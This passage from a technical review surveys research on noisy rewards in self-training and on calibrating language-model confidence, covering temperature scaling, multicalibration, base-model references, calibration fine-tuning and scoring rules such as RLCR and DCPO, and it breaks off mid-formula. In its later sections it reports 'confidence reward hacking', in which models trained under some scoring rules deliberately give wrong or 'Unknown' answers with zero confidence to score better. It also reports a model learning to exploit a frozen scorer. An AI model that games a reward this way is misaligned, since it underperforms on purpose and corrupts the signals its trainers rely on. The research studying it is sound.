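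Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted answers close to the right one. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first, but training ended with worse results, especially for Olmo. One-sided errors all teach the model to aim too high or too low, so they don't offset each other as errors on both sides can.

Random errors can harm some models, as Olmo's 80.0% shows. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies and concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, but it also cites a Llama 3.1 8B run that collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. The theory predicts that errors in that case would only slow learning.

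Wrong answer keys are a harder test, because the error on each question stays the same throughout training. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong answers that a model had generated, and trained on them for three passes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The 1.5-point drop suggests that a small share of wrong keys does little harm. The 9.8-point drop doesn't contradict Wilson and colleagues, because cancelling the errors doesn't help when no true signal is left.

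Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, observed directly that training on other questions helps with mislabelled ones. When half the answer keys were wrong, accuracy on the mislabelled questions at first rose as fast as on the others, and fell behind only later. They also found that a wrong key does more harm if the model sometimes gives that answer, because only then can training reinforce it. This is always true of a wrong majority answer, since the model produced it. With 90% of keys wrong, average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 24.8% before training to 21.7% when the wrong keys were answers the model sometimes gave, but rose to 36.2% when they were answers it would hardly ever give.

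### Confidence as a shared error

Nobody has measured the coherence of the errors that preference tuning adds to a model's confidence, so this is an inference. Suppose tuning raises confidence on every answer, so more wrong labels pass the confidence threshold. If those labels are wrong in different ways, the extra errors should mostly cancel in a large batch, and the main harm should be slower learning. Inflated confidence would then do less harm than the share of wrong labels suggests.

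Reward models prefer confident wording. If tuning has passed this preference on, so that a model's confidence also depends on style, the same bias affects every question. The errors should then add up rather than cancel, however many questions are in the batch.

The size of the tilt is uncertain. The learned reward model's 0.982 suggests that it is small, but that figure comes from mathematics, where the answers a reward model prefers may often be right. The tilt could be larger on questions where a confident tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is true. Wilson and colleagues point out that common misconceptions may be coherent in the same way.

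Errors from voting can also become coherent during training, so that the wrong labels all push towards one answer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with majority voting. By step 846, it answered "0" regardless of the question, much like the model that came to answer "1" to nearly every problem.

### From one update to a whole run

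Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted only 26 steps and used a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with two runs per reward. At step 20, the update from votes still delivered 98% of the true update and was 14° away from it. Yet on all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the most frequent of 64 answers (maj@64) rose from 0.747 to only 0.772 with votes, compared with 0.845 with true labels. The accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels, so voting achieved 90% of the gain for single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in maj@64.

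Misdirection within each batch does not seem to explain the gap. When Wilson and colleagues doubled the batch to 512 questions, voting was still 3.7 points behind on the hardest problems after ten steps, though that difference could be due to chance.

Part of the explanation may be that errors from different steps are slightly aligned. Between steps 3 and 11, their average cosine similarity was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for true gradients. The accumulated error grew as the number of steps to the power of 0.594, slightly faster than a comparable random walk, whose exponent was 0.540. If the alignment stayed at 0.030, the shared part of the errors would outweigh the rest after about 33 steps. These runs were shorter than that, but the runs in which He and colleagues saw collapse were far longer. Wang, Lu and colleagues named wrong labels as the main cause of such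 collapses, so the errors evidently do not cancel indefinitely.

Reusing a small set of questions is particularly risky because each question has more influence on the update and the same errors return on every pass. Wang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error of a model trained on majority votes, and the part of that limit that comes from wrong majorities does not shrink with more training data. The limit allows for lasting harm but does not prove that it occurs, though it did occur in their run on AIME 2025.

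Labels also need to come from the current model. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the samples with the original base model's majority answers, which were right on 33% of questions, compared with 35% for the current model's. The old labels produced only 63% of the true update, against 98% for current ones, and misdirection rose from 0.24 to 0.29. Pseudo-labels computed once before training could therefore lose much of their value as the model changes, even if they are nearly as accurate as fresh ones.

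## Recalibrating confidence when the data or the model shifts

If preference tuning has only inflated a model's confidence, one could correct the confidence scores before using them to filter or weight training data. This can work if labelled answers to the same kind of questions are available. The correction may fail on other kinds of questions, and it goes out of date as training changes the model.

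### Temperature scaling

The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's logits (the raw scores that it converts into probabilities) by a single number, the temperature T. A yes-or-no confidence c becomes

σ( log[c / (1 − c)] / T )

With T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.55.

To find T, one minimises the average −log of the corrected probability of the right answer over a set of questions with known answers. This is the pretraining loss with only one number to adjust. If a model is 95% confident in every answer and 81% of them are right, the loss is lowest at a corrected confidence of 0.81, so T is about 2.

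For yes-or-no confidence, changing the temperature cannot change the ranking. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that any correction that preserves the order of the confidences leaves AUROC unchanged. Such a correction can therefore help when confidence is compared with a threshold or used as a weight, but it doesn't change which answers fill a quota. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), higher temperatures lowered a Gemma model's ECE on yes-or-no questions about causal links and left its AUROC nearly unchanged.

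With more than two possible answers, a temperature can change how questions rank by confidence, as the earlier examples of sharpened votes showed. The new ranking can be better. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) measured confidence by the meaning of sampled answers and found that one fitted temperature improved both discrimination and calibration.

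Even when the ranking is intact, a single temperature may hardly improve the weights. In the earlier example of 200 preference pairs, tuning raised confidence from 0.95 to 0.98 on one half and from 0.60 to 0.95 on the other. The best temperature, 2.5, lowers these to 0.83 and 0.76. The average is then about right, but confidence is too low on the first half and still much too high on the second. If each pair is weighted by 2c − 1, wrong labels carry 20.7% of the total weight after the correction, compared with 21.9% before it and 11.4% with accurate confidence.

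### Separate corrections for separate groups

Multicalibration deals with uneven inflation by requiring confidence to be accurate within each of many possibly overlapping groups. A typical algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, replaces the confidence there with the group's actual accuracy at that level, and repeats until no large error remains.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that correcting confidence by topic alone can leave it miscalibrated within a topic. For Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so calibration seemed good. But when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, only 50.0% of its final answers were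 right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. A confidence threshold of 70% would have accepted both groups.

Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. On four sets of questions, this reduced the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with groups based on topic alone. Unlike a temperature, this correction can improve the ranking of yes-or-no confidence, because it can move one group's scores below another's. However, it requires labels. They also deliberately keep the corrected scores out of training, because using them as a reward would give the model an incentive to manipulate its reasoning.

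A simpler alternative is to vary the temperature from answer to answer. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) bases the temperature on each answer's confidence rank instead of on the confidence itself. This should be more robust when confidence rises or falls for all answers, provided that their order stays roughly the same.

### When the questions change

A temperature also depends on the questions used to fit it. Suppose the model with T = 2 is used in a domain where its raw confidence is still 95% but only 60% of its answers are right. The corrected confidence is 81%, which is 21 points too high. The right temperature for that domain would be about 7.

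*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites 2019 work by Ovadia and others, which found that calibration degrades under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up. A change of language can also be a distribution shift. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3 is calibrated only in English.

Afrin and Shihab had eight small language models judge another model's answers in eight domains, including mathematics, programming and summaries, and state the probability that each answer was right. They then fitted a temperature on 24 labelled answers from one domain and applied it to another. Over 448 transfers, average ECE fell from 0.393 to 0.281, but the Brier score got worse in 13% of them. A temperature fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain lowered ECE to 0.254 and made the Brier score worse in 9% of cases. The intervals around the 13% and 9% figures overlap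 almost completely, so the difference may be due to chance.

Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log-odds, did harm in 34% of transfers. The constant probably reflects how accurate the answers were in the original domain, and accuracy may differ in the next one. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on other domains, the share of answers that met a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5 also fell, from 74% to 37%.

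Recalibrating a model on unlabelled questions from the new domain is not guaranteed to work. Suppose the model's answers could be right either 25% or 75% of the time, and the unlabelled data would look identical in both cases. Any method using only these data must give the same confidence in both, and even the safest choice, 50%, is off by 25 percentage points in each. Afrin and Shihab use this example to prove that recalibrating without labels always requires some assumption about how confidence relates to accuracy.

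*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates confidence using agreement between answers instead of labels. When the test questions were in different languages from those used for fitting, the method's expected calibration error was 0.08, versus 0.14 for uncorrected token probabilities. But when the mathematics tests changed, a variant that starts from token probabilities did worse than the uncorrected probabilities.

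### Using the base model as a reference

For a preference-tuned model, the natural assumption is that its base model is still well calibrated. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, built disagreement-aware confidence alignment on it. The method gives both models the same unlabelled questions and chooses the temperature that minimises

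Σ pᵢ log( pᵢ / qᵢ(T) )

where pᵢ is the base model's probability for option i and qᵢ(T) is the tuned model's corrected probability. In effect, the base model's probabilities replace the labels. Only questions on which both models choose the same answer count.

When the base model and the tuned model choose the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the base model's confidence also estimates the tuned model's accuracy. When they choose different answers, the base model gives the tuned model's choice a low probability. That probability tends to be too low, because tuning usually improves accuracy.

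Suppose a tuned model is 95% confident on every question with two options. On four-fifths of the questions, the base model prefers the same answer with 70% confidence. On the rest, it prefers the other option and gives the tuned model's answer only 40%. Fitting the temperature to the base model's confidence on the agreed questions alone gives a temperature of 3.5 and a corrected confidence of 70%. Including the other questions raises the temperature to 5.1 and lowers the corrected confidence to 64%, which is 6 points too low if the tuned model is right 70% of the time.

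With two options, the best temperature for the disputed questions alone is infinite, because any finite temperature leaves confidence in the chosen option above one half. Luo and colleagues state that this holds for any number of options, whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an equal share of the probability, but that is too general. With more than two options, a finite temperature can fit best if the tuned model splits most of its probability between A and B, slightly favouring A, and the base model clearly favours B. Still, when they fitted a temperature on disputed questions only, it kept rising.

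They tested the method on MMLU with a separate temperature for each of its 57 subjects:

| ECE | Before | Base model as reference | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B Chat | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

Labels gave no consistent advantage here, partly because each subject had few of them. The base model can come from a different model family. With Gemma 3 12B as the reference, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) on medical questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

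In another of their experiments, a Llama 3.1 8B model answering medical questions had an ECE of 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Almost all of the increase after supervised fine-tuning therefore came from DPO. The correction lowered the three figures to 0.046, 0.054 and 0.060.

Because the method needs no labels, one can refit it whenever the questions change, as long as the base model is calibrated on the new ones. But a base model that is well calibrated over all questions may still be poorly calibrated on those where a second model chooses the same answer. An answer both models choose is more likely to be right, so the base model's confidence in it may be too low.

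Leaving out the disputed questions also keeps them from affecting the temperature, although the tuned model may be most overconfident on them. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the base and tuned models process disputed questions similarly in the early layers and then diverge sharply at one layer. Their method, Dual-Align, measures how evenly the tuned model's support for its answer is spread over the layers from that point on, and tries to match the spread in the base model. It gives this comparison more weight when the divergence is larger.

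| ECE | Before | Agreed questions only | Dual-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 |

A temperature fitted with labels reached 0.015 on the Llama model and 0.023 on the Qwen model, so labels still helped, at least on Llama. Dual-Align also produces a single temperature, so it cannot fix a bad ranking of yes-or-no answers.

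### Fine-tuning for calibration

Xiao and colleagues fine-tune the model itself on 3,000 labelled multiple-choice questions. This method, which they call calibration-aware fine-tuning, lowered the ECE of their four tuned models to between 0.024 and 0.065. Its basic form is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and adding an explicit calibration term made little difference. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning can restore confidence after reinforcement learning.

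Xiao and colleagues explain when this works using a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is in the calibratable regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it is in the non-calibratable regime and must keep some calibration error. For a well-trained model, the error is at most twice the distance between its accuracy and the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, such a model with 55% accuracy can have any ECE from 0 to 0.10, while one with 65% accuracy has an ECE above 0 and at most 0.10.

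Nobody knows where the line between the two regimes lies for a real model. High accuracy by itself probably doesn't prevent calibration, because a model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, wherever the line is. The second regime is therefore better understood as describing what happens when fine-tuning raises accuracy and confidence together.

For that case, a second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. It regularly sorts answers into bins by confidence and penalises the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. This version raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62.3% to 83.4%, while the basic version raised it to 64.1%. However, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the basic version. Both versions scored about 80% on school science questions outside the training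 data, so the extra accuracy did not transfer.

Calibration transferred better in that test, but a later study had much less favourable results. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shares several authors with the first study and used the same four models. The researchers trained or fitted on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, and tested on multiple-choice questions. They also introduced their own method, CALM, which fine-tunes the model on labelled text while adjusting a separate temperature and offset for each token to make the model's predictions on other text less certain.

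| ECE on new data | Xiao and colleagues: before / temperature / fine-tuning | Jin and colleagues: before / temperature / fine-tuning / CALM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu | 0.121 / 0.068 / 0.069 | 0.178 / 0.251 / 0.171 / 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.085 / 0.022 / 0.033 | 0.058 / 0.095 / 0.175 / 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.133 / 0.116 / 0.023 | 0.112 / 0.061 / 0.181 / 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.132 / 0.099 / 0.042 | 0.335 / 0.274 / 0.204 / 0.082 |

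The first study tested a mild shift, from multiple-choice questions on several subjects to ones on science, and both repairs helped every model. In the second study, each repair made calibration worse for two of the four models. CALM improved it for all four, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

The result was similar for open-ended questions. Jin and colleagues trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, measuring confidence as the share of sampled answers that had the same meaning. The average ECE was 0.085 without repair, 0.111 after the best version of calibration-aware fine-tuning, and 0.067 after CALM.

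The two studies also disagree about questions of the same kind as the training data. On these, Jin and colleagues found an ECE of about 0.24 for all four models after calibration-aware fine-tuning, far above the 0.024 to 0.065 in the first study. Their fine-tuned models gained 5 to 12 points in accuracy, compared with 1 to 4 in the first study, so the models may have been trained hard enough to reach the second regime. This is only a guess, because the training settings differed in other ways too. Fitting a temperature on labelled questions of the right kind gave a much lower ECE, 0.022 to 0.059, so this simplest repair is also the safest when such labels are available.

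*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also warns that calibration learned in training may transfer poorly and proposes adapting the model on unlabelled questions from the target task.

### When training changes the model

Self-training changes the model even if the questions stay the same. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 in each of its answers, 81% of them are right, and a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to the correct 0.81. A round of training then raises the confidence before scaling to 0.98 without changing any answers. The old temperature now gives 0.88, so a threshold of 0.85 that used to reject these answers accepts them.

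Sumit and colleagues measured how quickly a fitted temperature stops calibrating a model as training continues. Their starting model, Qwen3-1.7B, was so overconfident that it needed a temperature of about 10.5, which lowered ECE from 0.391 to 0.074. They kept that temperature through five rounds of training on the model's own answers and compared it with refitting on labels and with entropy matching, which chose the temperature that returned the average entropy of predictions on unlabelled questions to the starting model's value after temperature scaling.

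| ECE at the end | Original temperature | Entropy matching | Refitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Self-training with the focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| An 8B model trained on reference answers | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

After five rounds of ordinary self-training, the old temperature was nearly as good as a new one. When training changed confidence more, refitting mattered, but it hardly required labels. Entropy matching, which needs no labels, assumes that the model should be as uncertain as it was at the start. This was reasonable here because accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7% after ordinary self-training. In Wilson and colleagues' training on majority votes, accuracy rose by more than 20 points, and restoring the original entropy after such a gain could leave the model underconfident.

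These figures also describe confidence on test questions. Ordinary self-training used all the model's answers, without filtering or weighting them by the corrected confidence, so the experiment does not show that filtering or weighting would produce a better model.

Some of the drift is avoidable. If a model trains on fair samples from its own distribution, the expected change is zero:

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

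The probabilities always sum to 1, so on average no answer gains at the expense of another. Ordinary self-training departed from this by training on each answer twice and leaving out the least likely tokens when sampling. The entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds. In a single run that did neither, entropy stayed flat, but confidence on the multiple-choice test still ended up 7 points too low.

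Filtering by confidence breaks the same condition, because the answers it keeps are not a representative sample. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the answers, overconfidence got worse, though this result also comes from a single run. A confidence filter can therefore make the correction it relies on go out of date faster.

Some researchers have recalibrated during training. In a 2025 paper cited by Sumit and colleagues, Huang and others found that repeated self-improvement can make models increasingly overconfident. They compared calibrating once before training, once after it and at every iteration. CARE, the method that obtains labels for a fifth of the questions, also recalibrates during training when it refits its classifiers.

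In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) correct for drift without labels. In their experiments, the model's confidence kept rising until about step 100. Their method, DistriTTRL, stores the confidence of every sampled answer and, at each step, shifts the old values to line up with the current ones. It then fits two overlapping bell curves to all the values, treats answers under the curve centered on higher confidence as probably right, and takes a confidence-weighted vote among them. It also gives less weight to questions on which nearly all the sampled answers agree.

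The shift makes old and new confidences comparable, but it doesn't make either match accuracy. If the model has become more confident in its wrong answers, the shift preserves that error. Across five models, DistriTTRL raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests by 0.5 to 4.3 points compared with plain majority voting. The bell curves and stored confidences accounted for only 0.1 to 0.9 points of this. On the tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the total gain was 1.1 points, compared with 12.6 for training with an answer key.

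Taking confidence from a frozen model would avoid the drift, but the answers it scores would still change. CW-PO's small annotator stopped helping once the larger model wrote new answers, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the model being trained learned to exploit a frozen scorer. A frozen model is therefore better suited to weighting a fixed dataset than to rewarding answers that change during training.

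## Scoring rules that reward accurate confidence

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence after training has distorted it. Training can also reward accurate confidence directly, by comparing the confidence a model states with whether its answer is right. Someone has to supply the true outcomes, but this method can bring stated confidence close to accuracy on familiar kinds of questions, and it often improves how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

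### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule sets a penalty that depends on the stated confidence q and on whether the answer is right. It is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when q equals p, the true probability that the answer is right. The Brier score charges (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, so its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

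The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is proper. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30.

Absolute error looks similar but isn't a proper scoring rule. If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, the penalty is 1 − q when the answer is right and q when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is p + (1 − 2p)q. This is linear in q, so the model minimizes its expected penalty on an answer that is 70% likely to be right by stating 100% confidence. PPO-C, the corrected reward from Leng and colleagues, has the same weakness.

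### Paying for accuracy and honesty together

The Brier score alone is a bad reward for a model that also chooses the answer. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with the usual reward for correctness. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), pays

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

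where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that honestly states p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. An honest 50% attempt earns 0.25 and an honest 90% attempt earns 0.81, so the model always does better by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Log loss, which charges −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper. But if it replaces the Brier score in this reward, accuracy no longer always pays:

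| Chance of being right, honestly stated | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

When the reward is one point for a correct answer minus the log loss on the stated confidence, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence scores −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, which is better than an honest attempt until the chance of being right reaches about 65%. The problem arises because log loss has no upper limit. A right answer with 1% confidence loses 4.6 points, far more than the one point for being right.

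Damani and colleagues prove a general condition: at every confidence level q, the penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the reward for correctness. With the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1. With log loss, it grows without limit as q approaches zero.

### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

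| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, rated by a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness had an ECE on HotpotQA equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, as it would if it gave every answer 100% confidence. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also halved the calibration error on the other tests, to 0.21, which is still large. The second model in the table is another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on labelled answers to predict whether they are right. It did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA but worse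 on the other tests.

The model trained only for correctness already contained some of the information that RLCR needed. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, although its ECE was 0.36. This probability still tended to be higher for correct answers, even though the model's stated confidence no longer showed the difference. On the other tests, the AUROC of the answer probabilities was 0.60, worse than that of RLCR's stated confidence.

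Training on mathematics gave similar results. Compared with training for correctness only, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other tasks. Its accuracy was almost the same on mathematics (72.7% versus 72.9%) and slightly lower on other tasks (50.9% versus 52.5%). A variant that first learned from 500 written analyses of uncertainty had a lower ECE on other tasks, 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, largely because it put arbitrary numbers in the answer field. Adding a prompt instruction not to do this raised that accuracy to 49.8%.

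A run on Olmo 2 7B Instruct is more relevant to preference-tuned models. Compared with training for correctness only, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 but raised AUROC only from 0.51 to 0.58. On the other tests, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.20 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.65. So on familiar questions like HotpotQA's, RLCR corrected most of the error in the model's overall level of confidence, but that confidence still did a poor job of separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

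Most of the benefit comes from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues had the model trained only for correctness write this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was only 0.09 even without the analysis.

### When a wrong answer pays better

A model that deliberately answers wrongly to improve its confidence score is engaging in confidence reward hacking, a term from Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They looked for it by training Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with different rewards. On a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, accuracy was as follows:

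| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With twice the Brier score, an attempt with honestly stated confidence earns 2p² − p on average, where p is the model's chance of being right. This is negative when p is below 50%. The damage was greatest on hard questions, as expected from this formula. In one example, the model answered "Unknown" or something similar with zero confidence in six of eight attempts, and gave a real answer with a confidence of 60 or 70 in the other two. Log loss did no harm when Tan and colleagues reduced its weight enough that a right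 answer earned at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence the model could state.

Models don't always hack a reward, even when hacking would score higher. Doubling the Brier score hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it almost to zero on another. Qwen3 4B showed no sign of hacking when trained on that second set. Damani and colleagues found something similar with log loss. On a simple guessing game, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, but on HotpotQA it still reached 59.5% accuracy.

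Even the RLCR reward gives the model little incentive to attempt hard questions. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, giving it and reporting 10% confidence earns on average only 0.01 more than giving up, compared with 0.10 more under a reward for correctness alone. This may explain why RLCR training barely changed how often Qwen3 4B declined to answer hard HotpotQA questions. The rate was 27% before training and 25% after, while training for correctness alone reduced it to 6%. Accuracy on those questions was 18.9% with RLCR and 21.3% with the correctness reward. RLCR did cut Gemma 4 E2B's rate from 42% to 3%, so the effect doesn't occur in every model.

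A proper scoring rule does not guarantee good calibration in practice. Tan and colleagues designed a family of proper rules that penalize overconfidence more or less severely. After training with one of the most lenient, Gemma still had an ECE of 0.39, compared with 0.07 for the RLCR reward and 0.59 for a reward based on correctness alone. Reporting its true confidence would have earned the model the highest expected reward under the lenient rule, but the penalty for exaggerating was so small that training did not remove the exaggeration.

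In some runs, the average confidence of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept improving. The model would write that a source directly supported its answer, then state a confidence of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. Tan and colleagues think it was using a scale from 0 to 10 instead. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs. It also occurred when the reward depended only on correctness, so the scoring rule cannot be the whole cause. If every sampled answer to a question states 10, GRPO has no better-calibrated answer to reinforce.

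### Separating the two signals

RLCR gives a single reward for the whole response, so an error in the stated confidence also affects the training of the reasoning. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this puts accuracy and calibration in conflict.

They first explain why verifiable rewards cause overconfidence. The expected reward is the total probability of all right solutions, so a model can maximise it by putting all its probability on one of them. The model then learns to concentrate its probability this way even when the solution it chooses is wrong. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They go too far in claiming that a model must put all its probability on one solution to maximise the reward, because any mixture of right solutions earns the same reward.

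The second argument is that training for accuracy can move confidence in the wrong direction. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in half of its samples, with a confidence of 0.9 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.80, which is too high. Increasing the share of right answers to 60% raises average confidence to 0.82, while better calibration would require lowering it. Ma and colleagues prove that the accuracy and calibration gradients point in opposing directions for any overconfident model that is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

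This proof assumes that the accuracy confidence should match is fixed. But in the example, accuracy rises by 10 points and confidence by only 2, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22. The proof is also about single training steps, whereas Damani and colleagues' theorem is about the best possible model, which is both accurate and calibrated. The two results are compatible, but neither shows how much a combined reward reduces accuracy in practice.

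Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness. It rewards the confidence tokens for how close the stated confidence is to a target, which mixes the answer's own correctness with the share of correct answers in its group of G. That share varies less than a single outcome because averaging G answers divides the variance by G.

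These are averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B, with the model stating its confidence:

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO had the best accuracy and calibration, and both got worse without the separation. The evidence that RLCR reduces accuracy is weaker. Ma and colleagues' GRPO model scored 60.4% without stating a confidence, about four points above RLCR, but only 57.4% when it had to state one. In that fairer comparison, RLCR did worse on the two AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each, and better on the other three. RLCR did lose accuracy on programming, scoring 26.7% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 32.0% for GRPO and 31.4% for DCPO.

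Training confidence separately from correctness also did less well when Damani and colleagues tried it. They took a model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Learning both skills at once may help the model give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, or the model trained for correctness may have been a poor starting point.

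DCPO also has a theoretical flaw. Tan and colleagues point out that it uses absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose six of eight answers are right and the target gives equal weight to the group's accuracy and the individual answer's correctness. The target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which of its answers are right, it minimizes its expected error by always reporting the more common target, 0.875, although only 75% of the answers are right. DCPO's good results suggest that this bias matters less than the steadier signal, at least on these tests.

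### A supervised version

Reinforcement learning isn't necessary if the aim is only to correct stated confidence. ConfTuner, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, introduced, uses ordinary fine-tuning. The model answers a question and begins to state its confidence. ConfTuner then reads off the probability wᵢ that the model gives to each possible value i from 0 to 100 and minimises

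Σ wᵢ (correct − i/100)²

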